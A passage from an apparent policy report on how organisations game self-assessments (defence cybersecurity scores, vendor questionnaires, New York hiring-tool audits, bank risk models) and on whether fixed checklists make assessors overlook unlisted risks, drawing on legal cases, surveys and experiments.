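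The third step was outside checking. The Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) set up the current scheme in order to verify that contractors had really implemented the measures. Despite its name, CMMC is no longer much of a maturity model, because companies don't climb from one level to the next. The sensitivity of the data in a contract determines the level:

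| Level | Data | Requirements | Assessor under the original plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information | 15 | The company, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | An accredited outside firm, or the company itself for less sensitive cases, every three years |
| 3 | The most critical controlled information | 134 | DIBCAC, every three years |

Phase I began on 10 November 2025 and relied on self-assessment. Phase II, which would have brought in the outside firms on a large scale, was due a year later.

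### How a contractor loses points

Every contractor starts with 110 points and loses some for each requirement it doesn't meet:

| Points lost | Number of requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | Letting only authorised people into the system |
| 3 | 14 | Assessing risk periodically |
| 1 | 51 | Keeping a log of who enters the building |

The remaining requirement, a written security plan, carries no points because assessors can't score a company without one. A company that failed everything else would lose 313 points and finish on −203. Two of the five-point requirements allow partial credit. For example, a company with no multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone) loses five points, but one that uses it only for remote staff and administrators loses three.

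The scale is easy to misread. *What is SPRS?*, a guide by the security vendor RADICL, points out that a score of zero doesn't mean a company has reached some basic level of security. A company could score zero with 22 serious gaps or with 66 mostly minor ones.

Knowing the weights isn't necessarily harmful. A contractor that wants to raise its score quickly will start with the five-point requirements, which matter most to the department. The Level 2 rules also make it hard to pass by collecting easy points. A contractor needs at least 88 points and, with an exception for some encryption, can postpone only one-point requirements. It then has 180 days to finish them. So a contractor with a single five-point gap scores 105 and normally fails, while one with 22 one-point gaps scores 88 and passes conditionally.

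This design is better than Canada's, where any combination of answers that adds up to 60 earns the deduction. But it protects the department only if the answers are true.

### What assessors found

CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* reports that in 2022 the inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all of them in violation of the NIST standards. The sample is small, and a company can violate the standards by missing one of 110 requirements. Two legal cases better show how wrong a score can be.

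MORSECORP, a contractor for the Army and Air Force, scored itself at 104. An outside consultant put the real score at −142, according to DTC's *Your SPRS Score Is a First Impression*, a vendor's guide for contractors. A company has to miss at least 56 requirements to score that low. The consultant reported the lower score in July 2022, but MORSECORP didn't correct the database until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena.

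In March 2025 the defence contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. *For Better or MORSE* (Byers, Chao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the first such settlement over a contractor's failure to update its own score after an outside assessment came in lower. The Act also lets private people sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds, and the whistleblower in this case received $851,000 (Department of Justice, *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*).

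The second company, LOGZONE, had Navy contracts and posted a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. DIBCAC reviewed it in 2024 and found a score of −170, which means at least 76 requirements were unmet, according to Petronella Technology Group, another vendor, citing the Justice Department's account. LOGZONE settled for about $507,000. According to Summit 7's *A Perfect SPRS Score Turned Into a $507K Settlement*, no whistleblower was involved, and perfect scores had been attracting the assessors' attention.

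These cases don't show how much the average contractor overstates its score, because assessors go where they suspect a problem and prosecutors choose the worst examples. RADICL says the average score in its first assessments of new clients is well below 50, but companies that hire a security vendor may need more help than most.

Neither case required clever use of the scoring rules. A company that claims 110 when its true score is −170 is misreporting, and it could have done so under any weights. There was no minimum score for eligibility in 2021, so a more likely reason for the false score is that the contract already required all 110 measures. An honest low score would have been a written admission that the company was breaking its contract.

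Scores can also be too high without anyone lying. The Cyber AB (2026), the non-profit body that accredits the outside assessors, admits that its own self-assessments lacked the rigour of the later checks. It explains that when IT staff report a gap to their managers, they may seem to be reporting their own failure. The Cyber AB has an obvious interest in arguing for outside assessment, but its explanation is convincing and would apply equally to the team that built the claims model.

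The threat of prosecution may be too weak to change this. The US Small Business Administration estimates that compliance and certification can cost a small firm up to $594,000. If the penalty for a false score were $4.6 million, a firm facing that cost and caring only about money would expect to save by cheating unless it thought the chance of being caught was above about 13%. If the penalty were LOGZONE's $507,000, the firm would save even if it were certain to be caught. Real firms also worry about legal fees, lost contracts and having to fix the gaps anyway, so this calculation overstates the temptation to cheat. But managers know that few companies are inspected.

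### Contractors who doubt their own scores

In May 2026, Merrill Research surveyed 302 defence contractors for CyberSheath, a company that sells compliance services. The average self-reported score was +51, up from +33 in 2025. But according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026), only 65% were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024. With 302 respondents, sampling error is around five percentage points either way, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the drop.

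Contractors may have inflated their scores as the stakes rose, since the minimum of 88 points took effect in November 2025, between the two surveys. But they were also spending more on compliance, an average of $155,204 a year, so some of the increase is probably real. Confidence may have fallen because companies learned more about their own gaps. When they did the survey, they still expected outside assessors to arrive in November, and many would have been running practice assessments. A company that finds some gaps may reasonably suspect there are more.

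The survey doesn't show which explanation is right, because companies reported their own scores and nobody re-scored them. CyberSheath also benefits when contractors are worried. Still, an average of +51 means a typical company admits to losing about 59 points, more than eight years after the deadline for meeting every requirement. Many contractors are willing to report low scores, so self-scores can be useful even though some are very inaccurate.

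### The suspension of outside assessment

On 13 July 2026 the Defense Department suspended Phase II. Contracting officers had to remove outside-assessment requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). The statement by the department's chief information officer keeps the self-assessments in force and adds "select government-led assessments".

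The department's main reason was the cost to small businesses. The Pentagon had estimated that an initial Level 2 assessment by an outside firm would cost a small company about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessors and the rest for preparation and staff time. The estimate didn't include the cost of meeting the requirements, since companies should already have met them. CSIS notes that some critics confuse the two costs.

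Capacity was another problem. By the end of 2025 there were 92 authorised assessment firms and 633 certified assessors. The department had estimated that about 77,000 companies would eventually need an outside assessment. To assess them all in three years, each firm would have to do more than five a week, though the number of firms was growing. GAO warned in March 2026 that the department hadn't documented how it would deal with a shortage. Officials said they could issue waivers, but GAO replied that too many could defeat the purpose of the programme.

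A task force had 60 days to review the scheme. The chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said the department had received over 1,100 responses and more than half supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). She wanted a scheme that depended less on a company's condition on one day. Her criticism is fair, since a certificate lasts three years and a network can change in a week.

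The review had produced options but no decision by the end of October. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, a vendor's summary of that reporting, lists clearer guidance for assessors, credit for work done under other security frameworks, and a narrower restart of Phase II. It also says many respondents complained about software licences, specialised systems and documentation. These are largely costs of meeting the standard, which suspending the outside assessments does little to reduce.

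Contractors now need a minimum score to win some contracts, and they calculate it themselves, so they have more reason to overstate it than in 2021, when any score was enough. In *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (2026), the lawyers Ramish and Prince argue that contractors face more legal risk without outside assessors, because the government will scrutinise their own statements more closely. But prosecutors can act only after someone finds the false score.

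Contractors choose and pay the outside firms that assess them, which gives those firms a reason to be lenient. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) recommended a quality assurance process to ensure that the firms meet all the requirements.

Checking can also change how companies game an assessment. The Cyber AB says that it spent significant time on documents and exercises needed only to satisfy assessors, including risk assessments written to match the keywords they looked for. A company that expects assessors to visit will find it harder to claim a login system that doesn't exist, but it can still write policies that nobody reads.

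The Pentagon could pay outside firms to re-score 300 companies chosen at random, which would be cheaper than assessing 77,000. At $31,000 each, this would cost about $9 million, plus the companies' own time. The government would then know how inflated the scores are on average, which it cannot learn from prosecutions.

### Security questionnaires

Companies that buy software or services check their suppliers in a similar way, usually with less verification. The two best-known standard forms are the Standardized Information Gathering questionnaire (SIG), from Shared Assessments, and the Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (CAIQ), from the Cloud Security Alliance. SIG users choose questions from a large bank, sending several hundred to a critical supplier and fewer to a minor one. Version 4 of the CAIQ has 261 yes/no questions, each linked to a security measure in the Alliance's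 catalogue. Cloud providers can post their answers in a public register.

Neither form produces an official total like the Pentagon's, but suppliers know that answering "no" may lose them a sale, and buyers rarely visit to check a "yes" answer.

Buyers seem to know this. In 2020 RiskRecon and the Cyentia Institute surveyed 154 people who manage supplier risk. Most used questionnaires, and 81% said that at least three quarters of their suppliers claimed to meet every requirement. Only 14% were highly confident that suppliers did meet them. RiskRecon had a reason to publicise these doubts, because it sells a rival product, security ratings based on outside scans of companies' networks. The survey also measured buyers' trust rather than suppliers' honesty.

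Insurers have better data because they eventually learn which customers were attacked. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, an insurance broker, compared questionnaires from hundreds of organisations with its claims records. Organisations that said they used hardening techniques, such as switching off features they didn't need, were more than five times less likely to have had a cyber incident. Marsh found that multi-factor authentication made much less difference and helped only when an organisation used it for all its important systems.

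So the answers contain information, even though nobody verified them. However, careful organisations may harden their systems and also take many other sensible steps, so hardening may deserve only part of the credit. Marsh also sells advice on these measures. The result on authentication points to a common weakness of yes/no questions, since a company that uses authentication for one system out of fifty can answer "yes" without lying outright.

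International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication. Travelers checked this answer only when it faced a claim after a ransomware attack. It said that the authentication protected only the firewall, and sued in an American court in 2022 to cancel the policy. The two companies then agreed to cancel it.

Language models have made questionnaires quicker to complete. Several software companies sell tools that draft answers from a supplier's policies and previous replies. This saves skilled staff from repeatedly typing the same answers and should reduce contradictions. But a tool that works from old answers will repeat an old exaggeration to every new customer, and staff who only approve a draft are less likely to notice a problem. A tool that also reads the settings of the supplier's systems could be more accurate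 than a tired employee, if the supplier lets it report unfavourable findings.

In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance began offering to use a language model to grade the answers in its register. This can catch vague or incomplete answers. But a model that reads only the answers can't detect that a server lacks a second login step, and a supplier could use another model to write answers that get good grades.

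### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 applies a fixed measure to AI itself. Since July 2023, employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates have had to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. If a tool selects 30% of men and 24% of women, the ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. For tools that give scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

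A fixed ratio can look better than the tool deserves, because the law doesn't require a separate ratio for each job. Suppose an employer uses one tool for two jobs:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Office job | 40 of 200 (20%) | 24 of 160 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Both together | 120 of 300 (40%) | 144 of 360 (40%) | 1.00 |

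Women do worse in both jobs, but the combined ratio is perfect because more of them applied for the job that is easier to get. An employer could produce this result by accident, and one that understood the arithmetic could pool the data deliberately.

But employers have an easier way to avoid a bad ratio. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the interview as much weight as the tool, and then the tool needs no audit. The employer doesn't have to explain this decision to anyone.

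For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for audits on the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers couldn't tell which of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers have so much discretion over whether it covers them. Some don't use such tools, some use them in ways that fall outside the rules, and some are probably ignoring the law.

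Official checks have been weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had received only two complaints in about two years, and most of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about the law never reached the department. Complaints are as poor a guide here as they would be for the claims model, because applicants who get no notice rarely know that a tool was used.

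The city sets no minimum ratio, so no employer can fail an audit. Employers still have a reason to avoid one, because a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. An employer that isn't sure whether the law applies may decide that a small fine is better than publishing evidence against itself.

### Banks' own risk models

If gaming came from everyone knowing the same questions, organisations that designed their own assessments should do much less of it. Banking regulators have tried letting banks design their own. Banks have to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that losses don't fall on depositors, and riskier loans require more capital. Until the mid-2000s, regulators assigned the same fixed weights to broad classes of loans. Under Basel II, a 2004 international agreement, large banks could instead estimate the risk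 of each loan with their own models, once their supervisor had approved the models.

The reasoning was similar to the case for local design, since a bank knows more about its borrowers than any regulator does. But the estimates also determine how much capital the bank needs. For a €100 million loan with a standard weight of 100%, a bank needs at least €8 million of capital. If its own model gives a weight of 40%, the minimum falls to €3.2 million, and the bank can use the difference to make more loans.

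Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied loans by German banks after the change in 2007. Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years the same bank had some loans under its own model and others under the standard weights, which let the researchers compare loans within a bank. They found that banks systematically underreported risk when they used their own models, and that banks with more to gain from underreporting did it more.

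The banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated, which suggests that their lending staff knew about it. Building the models in good years before a financial crisis could have led to honest errors, but these would not easily explain why banks with more to gain understated risk more.

Locally designed models were also hard to compare. In 2013 the Basel Committee, the group of regulators behind the agreement, published an exercise in which 32 large banks estimated the risk of the same hypothetical borrowers. Their estimates differed enough to move a bank's reported capital ratio by as much as two percentage points in either direction from a benchmark of 10%.

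Regulators responded in 2017 by adding a floor. Once it is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the loan above were the bank's only asset, the bank would need at least €5.8 million of capital, whatever risk weight its model produced. The EU began phasing in the floor in 2025 and will reach 72.5% in 2030.

A bank can still use local knowledge under this rule, but it gains nothing from understating its risk beyond a certain point. However, the floor requires a bank whose loans are very safe to hold more capital than it needs, which gives the bank a reason to look for riskier loans. A similar rule for the claims model could let the benefits agency use its own assessment but forbid it from rating the model more than one level below the result from the ministry's form.

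### Uniformity, stakes and verification

The banks show that organisations can game an assessment without a uniform tool. Whether an organisation understates its risk seems to depend more on what it gains and who checks. The German banks all worked under the same rules, but those with more to gain understated their risk more. The defence scores are weaker evidence for this, because contractors were also improving their security while the stakes rose.

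The effect of verification is hardest to isolate in these cases, because checks were usually weak and the best checkers picked suspicious cases. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat did isolate the effect. Industrial plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, randomly assigned some plants to a system in which a central fund paid the auditors, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, and engineers repeated some of the measurements. The pollution limits stayed the same.

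Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the limit when the true figure was higher. Under the new one, they reported much more truthfully, and the plants then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the payment, the random assignment or the re-measuring mattered most. But it suggests that hiring outsiders isn't enough if the organisation can choose and pay them, as defence contractors and New York employers do.

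One drawback of uniform questions is that people learn what assessors want to read. The Cyber AB's keyword-matched documents are an example. But a common method makes it easier to prove that an answer is false. DIBCAC could show that LOGZONE's score of 110 was really −170 because both numbers came from the same formula.

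## Whether a fixed list hides new risks

An agency can answer every question on the ministry's form honestly and still miss the most important risk because no question covers it. For instance, the form has no question about disability claimants who apply only on their good days. Supporters of local design add that the form makes this worse, because a caseworker who would otherwise have thought of those claimants may stop looking for risks after the last question.

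Psychologists and accounting researchers tested this worry long before governments began assessing AI systems. Their results partly support it.

### A car that won't start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published experiments with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. Their tree covered the reasons a car won't start. College students imagined 100 trips delayed by starting trouble and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980, *Facts vs. Fears*).

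One group saw a tree with six named branches and a seventh called "All Other Problems". Two smaller groups saw trees without three of the six named branches. All the students read that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

| Cause of the delay | Full tree (93 students) | Starting system, ignition and mischief removed (29) | Battery, fuel and engine removed (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
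| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% |
| Correct share for "all other problems", going by the full tree | 7.8% | 46.8% | 61.1% |

Students who noticed the gaps would have moved the missing share into "all other problems", but hardly any of it went there. Deleting the three missing branches from the first group's answers and scaling the rest up to 100% gives 43% for the battery, 32% for fuel, 12% for the engine and 13% for everything else. The 29 students gave 43%, 31%, 12% and 14%, almost exactly as if the missing causes, such as ignition faults, did not exist. The 26 students with the other short tree did a little better, putting 23% in "all other problems" where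 scaling would have given 17%.

A second study found the same result, and also that people who saw a short tree thought starting failures of every kind were less likely. This may be the more worrying finding for the ministry, because it suggests that a form with gaps could make a system look safer overall.

The researchers also tested professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw a shorter one without the starting system, ignition and mischief. The share they gave to "all other problems" was 6% with the full tree and 21.5% with the short one, when it should have risen to 44.1%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems slightly harsh, because the mechanics moved about 40% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for students who saw the same short tree. With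 groups this small the gap could be partly luck. Experience probably helps somewhat, but the mechanics still failed to account for more than half of the missing share.

Many forms end with a box for "other risks", which serves the same purpose as the "All Other Problems" category. The students had that category and a warning that the list was incomplete, but neither helped much.

The way a list divides up its subject matters too. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (2012 reprint), report that people thought a branch more important when it appeared as two branches. Canada's questionnaire has 16 questions about data and one about the type of decision, so staff may conclude that data is the main problem, however the points table weights it.

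But no group in these tests worked without a tree, and some of the students might have forgotten the ignition on a blank sheet of paper as well. The same numbers can even support a prescribed tool, since students who saw the starting, ignition and mischief branches attributed 39% of failures to them, while students who didn't see those branches barely allowed for such failures. So the experiment is good evidence that a long list beats a short one, but it didn't test whether a short list beats no list.

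### Auditors looking for fraud

Accounting researchers have compared auditors who use a fixed list with auditors who don't. Auditors checking a company's accounts look for "red flags", or warning signs of fraud, such as managers whose bonuses depend on the company's earnings. Audit firms turned these signs into checklists. *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments* (van Rinsum, Maas and Stolker, 2013) describes an experiment, published by Pincus in 1989, in which auditors who had to use a red-flag questionnaire were less likely to identify a fraud case correctly than auditors without one.

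Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, got a similar result with 69 auditors and a real fraud case on which the US securities regulator had taken action. Auditors who used a standard checklist rated the risk lower than those who did not, although the company was committing fraud.

The researchers also varied whether the auditors had a standard programme of audit procedures to start from. Auditors with the standard programme designed less effective plans for finding the fraud, measured against procedures that a panel of experts had approved, and were no more willing to consult a fraud specialist. In general, auditors who rated the risk higher were more willing to consult one, so a checklist that lowers the rating could also make auditors less likely to seek that help.

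One explanation is what psychologists call the dilution effect, in which irrelevant information makes a judgement less extreme. An alarming item seems less serious to an auditor who has just ticked off 20 harmless ones than it would have alone. Similarly, the claims team could underestimate the risk to claimants with fluctuating illnesses after answering 40 questions about passwords, data storage and staff training and finding nothing wrong.

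These studies should be read with some caution. Asare and Wright used a single case, which was a fraud, so anything that made auditors less suspicious was bound to look bad. They couldn't tell whether the checklist would also have prevented false alarms at honest companies. Fraud is also a special kind of risk because the people responsible try to hide it and can read the auditors' checklist too. There is no such concealment when a model misjudges claimants because of the day they filled in the form.

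Other experiments had different results. In the research that van Rinsum and colleagues review, auditors with an internal control questionnaire found more weaknesses in a company's controls than auditors without one, and a checklist that helped auditors recall what they knew improved their probability estimates. In a 1997 study, a fraud checklist made no difference, but a more advanced expert system helped auditors tell fraud from non-fraud. Lists may work well for problems that recur in much the same form, such as missing controls, and badly for problems that vary from case to case. Most AI systems have both kinds of problem.

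The experiment by van Rinsum and colleagues comes closest to addressing the worry about unlisted risks. They asked 55 experienced auditors from a large firm in the Netherlands to judge the accounts of a fictitious company. The company used aggressive accounting methods, which made its earnings look better without breaking any explicit rule. Half the auditors first had to complete a checklist on whether the accounts disclosed everything they should. The checklist had no bearing on whether the methods were appropriate, but the auditors who completed it judged them more acceptable.

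The effect was stronger among auditors who believed that the company's management had hired them than among those who believed an independent committee had. This suggests that a completed checklist partly serves as an excuse, and that people with a reason to approve use it more. The benefits agency's assessors usually work for the same managers who want to launch the model, so they could well treat a form about data and oversight as reassurance about other risks.

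### What the Australian pilot adds

The Australian pilot is still the main evidence that a common form uncovers new risks. In 15 of the 23 surveys, staff said the tool had revealed risks their existing processes would have missed. They answered no in seven and left the question blank in one.

This result and the fault-tree result don't conflict, because the surveys compared the tool with whatever the agency did before. An agency that had done very little risk assessment would find new risks with almost any form. Staff couldn't report risks that both the old process and the new tool had missed.

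The tool was also not entirely a fixed list. The open-ended risk questions in its third section covered a wide range of possible effects, some abstract or indirect. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, 13 of the 23 surveys were about assessments that ended with that section, and the other ten were about longer ones. So at least five of the 15 positive answers must have come from staff whose assessments covered only the first three of eleven sections, and a few broad questions seem to have been enough for them.

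But staff also found these questions the hardest. In response, the Digital Transformation Agency planned more objective criteria, which would make the tool more like the kind of list that the auditors used.

The pilot was a weak test of difficult cases because most of the projects were low-risk and at an early stage. Fourteen assessments went beyond the third section, but none finished every step, partly because the pilot lasted only three months. None got through the legal review. Five of the 21 agencies did not return a survey, and agencies that found the tool useless may have been less likely to respond.

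### Students and three forms

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) looked more directly at how forms change the harms that people name. In a classroom study in March 2023, 38 university students worked in teams of three or four, playing a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of the users. They considered an imaginary company with a very realistic AI video agent. For half the teams, the agent was a general-purpose product whose users could choose its character. For the others, it conducted first interviews with job applicants. Each team filled in one of three real forms, from Canada's Treasury Board, the US government's council of chief information officers, or Microsoft.

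Before and after the exercise, each student chose the most urgent value for the product, such as safety or fairness, and wrote down the three issues the developers should address most carefully. Half of the students chose a different value afterwards. Average concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 on a five-point scale, and average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94.

The new issues students listed depended on which form they had used. Five students who had used Microsoft's form, which had a question about stereotyping, listed it afterwards, and nobody else did. Several who had used the American form worried about children, and it was the only one of the three with a question about people under 18. People therefore seem to think of a harm when a form includes a question about it and miss it when the question is left out.

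Some students listed job losses or the need for an audit trail, which no student had mentioned before the exercise. More students also suggested ways to reduce harms. These are good signs for forms in general.

It is less clear whether the forms helped students see more risks or only different ones. Each student could list only three issues, so naming a new one usually meant dropping an old one, and nobody checked whether the old one was more important. No group discussed the product without a form, so the discussion alone could have produced some of the changes. Johnson and Heidari did not test for statistical significance, and they point out that students lack the knowledge practitioners would bring. The exercise also had to fit into an 80-minute class, whereas most Australian staff spent one to five days completing the document.

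### How complete a list has to be

A calculation shows how both sides can be right. Suppose the claims team would think of 40% of the model's risks without the ministry's form. With the form, it considers 90% of the listed risks but only 10% of the others, because it relies on the form. If the form covers three-quarters of the risks, the team will consider 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10%, or 70% of them, which is a clear improvement on 40%.

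On these figures, a form is better than none as long as it covers more than 37.5% of the risks. At 37.5%, finding 90% of the listed risks and 10% of the rest means finding 40% overall, the same share as without a form.

But this counts all risks equally. The form also cuts the chance of spotting an unlisted risk from 40% to 10%, and unlisted risks may be the worst ones because nobody has prepared for them. If the form covers three-quarters of the risks, the unlisted ones would have to be five times as harmful as the listed ones, on average, before the form did more harm than good. If it covers half, they would have to be only 1.7 times as harmful.

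The figures are invented, and a ministry would need experiments with its own staff to replace them. The trend is more reliable than the numbers. As the technology changes, a form that nobody revises covers a smaller share of the risks each year, so it can start out helpful and become harmful.

### A bank tool that its owners retired

American bank regulators faced this problem with a cybersecurity form. In June 2015 the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), which coordinates bank supervision, released the Cybersecurity Assessment Tool. Banks could use it voluntarily to identify their risks and rate their preparedness by maturity level.

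In August 2024 the regulators announced that they would withdraw the tool, and they removed it on 31 August 2025. They explained in FFIEC's *CAT Sunset Statement* that its security measures were still sound, but that newer government guidance had appeared, including version 2.0 of NIST's cybersecurity framework and a set of performance goals from the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. They decided not to update the tool to reflect that guidance.

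Banks can now use either of those documents directly. The regulators also mentioned two industry products, the Cyber Risk Institute's profile and the Center for Internet Security's controls, without endorsing any of them. In *Sunset of FFIEC Cybersecurity Assessment Tool* (2024), the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, passed the same advice to the banks it supervises.

The regulators retired the tool responsibly. Banks had a year's notice and several alternatives, and the outdated tool was not left on the regulators' website for people to trust. If its measures were still sound, its weakness was what it left out, and a bank with excellent ratings could not have learned that from the tool.

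The regulators also pointed out that self-assessment tools are not examination programmes, and that examiners may look at areas the tools don't cover as risks evolve. A ministry that sorted 200 AI systems by their scores couldn't retire its form so easily, because it would have no other way to compare them until a new form was ready. But it would also have a stronger reason to keep its form current than a regulator whose form is voluntary.

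It is also harder now for banks to compare themselves with their peers, since one may use NIST's framework and another the industry profile. According to OCC (2024), a notice from the regulator of national banks, the regulator of credit unions, which are cooperative banks, will continue to support a tool derived from the one that other regulators withdrew. That may make sense for small institutions that know the tool well, as long as somebody adds what was missing.

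### What an update costs

The bank regulators didn't publish the cost of updating their tool. By a rough estimate, writing new questions for the ministry's form would be the smaller part of the work. If three officials spent four months on the questions, that would take one person-year. If agencies then had to reassess all 200 systems at two days each, that would take 400 working days, or nearly two more person-years. Agencies would also have to retrain staff and change their software, and any agency that relies on an equivalence clause would have to compare its own process with the new form.

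A revision also breaks the series of scores, as Canada's revisions did, so officials who value those statistics have a reason to delay it.

Both problems are much smaller if the ministry adds questions without changing the old ones. Five new questions at 20 minutes each would take 200 teams about 330 hours, or 45 working days. If the ministry gave the new questions no points until the next full revision, old and new scores would still be comparable. The ministry would also learn from the answers how common the new risk is, which it needs to know before deciding how many points to assign.

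The drawback is that additions accumulate. *The Differences In Perceived Level Of Fraud-Detecting Effectiveness* (Moyes, 2007) reports that the American auditing standard's list of fraud warning signs grew from 25 to 42 when a new standard replaced the old one. Yet in a 1986 study, audit partners considered only a third of the warning signs they were asked about to be significant predictors of fraud. The dilution effect suggests that a longer list of weak signs could make the strong ones easier to overlook. A full revision should therefore remove questions too, even though this means starting a new series of scores.

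The less often the ministry revises the form, the longer new risks go uncovered. If revisions come every two years and take six months to prepare, a risk that appears at a random time will be missing from the form for a year and a half on average. If they come every ten years, the average gap is five and a half years. An emergency addition could shorten the gap, but only if somebody has noticed the risk.

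### Catching a risk that no question covers

Open questions are the easiest way to notice a risk that a fixed list leaves out, but their wording matters. The fault-tree results suggest that an "other risks" box will mostly stay empty, and more demanding questions seem to work better. According to the Journal of Accountancy, research has found that auditors who answered open-ended questions, which encouraged them to develop their own risk factors, outperformed auditors who relied on a checklist. In a 2008 thesis, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors found more relevant fraud risks when the researcher prompted them to connect warning signs to what managers were trying to achieve.

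In the thesis, auditors who found more relevant risks also chose more relevant procedures, but those who listed more irrelevant risks chose more irrelevant procedures. A claims team asked for long answers may therefore write down 30 speculative harms and spend its testing budget on the wrong ones. Discussing an unlikely hazard can also make it seem more likely. Slovic and colleagues give the example of biologists who raised the remote dangers of recombinant DNA research and regretted it when the public debate went beyond the evidence.

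The prompts that help seem to focus attention on how harm would happen. For the claims model, the ministry could ask staff how the information on a claim might differ from the claimant's real condition. An experienced caseworker would probably mention people who apply on their good days. The same question would work at the border, where a traveller's face may no longer match an old photograph.

Past accidents suggest other prompts of this kind. Slovic and colleagues list ways experts have overlooked paths to disaster, and several involve connections between parts that looked safe separately. In 1975, one fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their control cables ran too close together. An AI form that gives separate credit for human review, appeals and monitoring has a similar weakness if all three rely on the same faulty claims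 record. Staff could be asked to name one failure that would disable several safeguards at once.

Another example is how people respond to protection. Dams and levees encourage building on flood plains, which can make the average yearly loss higher than before. Similarly, caseworkers may check claims less carefully once they know a model has already checked them.

Questions like these should go out of date slowly because they don't mention specific technologies. They are also harder to answer than a question about whether the system uses personal data, as the Australian staff found with their own broad prompts. A ministry that uses them will need good guidance and will have to involve people who know the service.

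The order of the questions may matter as well. Before they saw any form, the students in the classroom study had already named harms specific to their product, such as job applicants beating the interviewer by reciting keywords. If a list narrows what people consider, staff should write down their own concerns before they see the standard questions. This is an inference from the experiments, which did not test it. The ministry could easily test it by putting the open question at the start of the form for half of its agencies and at the end for the other half, then counting the risks each half reports.

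Somebody would also have to read the answers. At five minutes each, 200 answers would take about 17 hours. If four agencies independently mention the same unlisted risk, it is a good candidate to add to the next version of the form.

Incident reports can reveal harms that nobody thought of, but only after someone has suffered them. They also draw attention mainly to recent harms. Slovic and colleagues quote the geographer Robert Kates, who studied people living on flood plains and found that they worried only about losses no larger than those from floods they remembered. Similarly, purchases of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall as memories fade. If officials revise a form only in response to incidents, it will cover recent harms better than those that have not yet occurred.

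Random checks can find new risks without an incident or a list to prompt them. Suppose that each year the agency picks 300 claims at random from those the model rejected and has caseworkers decide them again without seeing the model's answer. If 1% of the rejections are wrong in a way the caseworkers can recognise, there is a 95% chance that the sample will include at least one, whatever caused the mistake. The ministry can then look into the cause and add a question about it.

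But caseworkers who see only the same forms will misjudge people who fill them in on good days, just as the model does. To find that error, the agency would have to telephone some rejected claimants and ask how they manage on a bad day.

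## What organisations do when they design their own assessments

Supporters of local design expect organisations to write more precise questions about their own systems than a ministry could. New Zealand's government agencies have had almost complete freedom, because they could choose whether to assess their algorithms at all and nobody checked. Large online platforms in the EU have less freedom. They must assess themselves every year, publish the results and pay for an outside audit, but they choose the method. The companies that build the most capable AI models first wrote safety rules voluntarily, and some American states now require them to publish those rules.

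### New Zealand's Algorithm Charter

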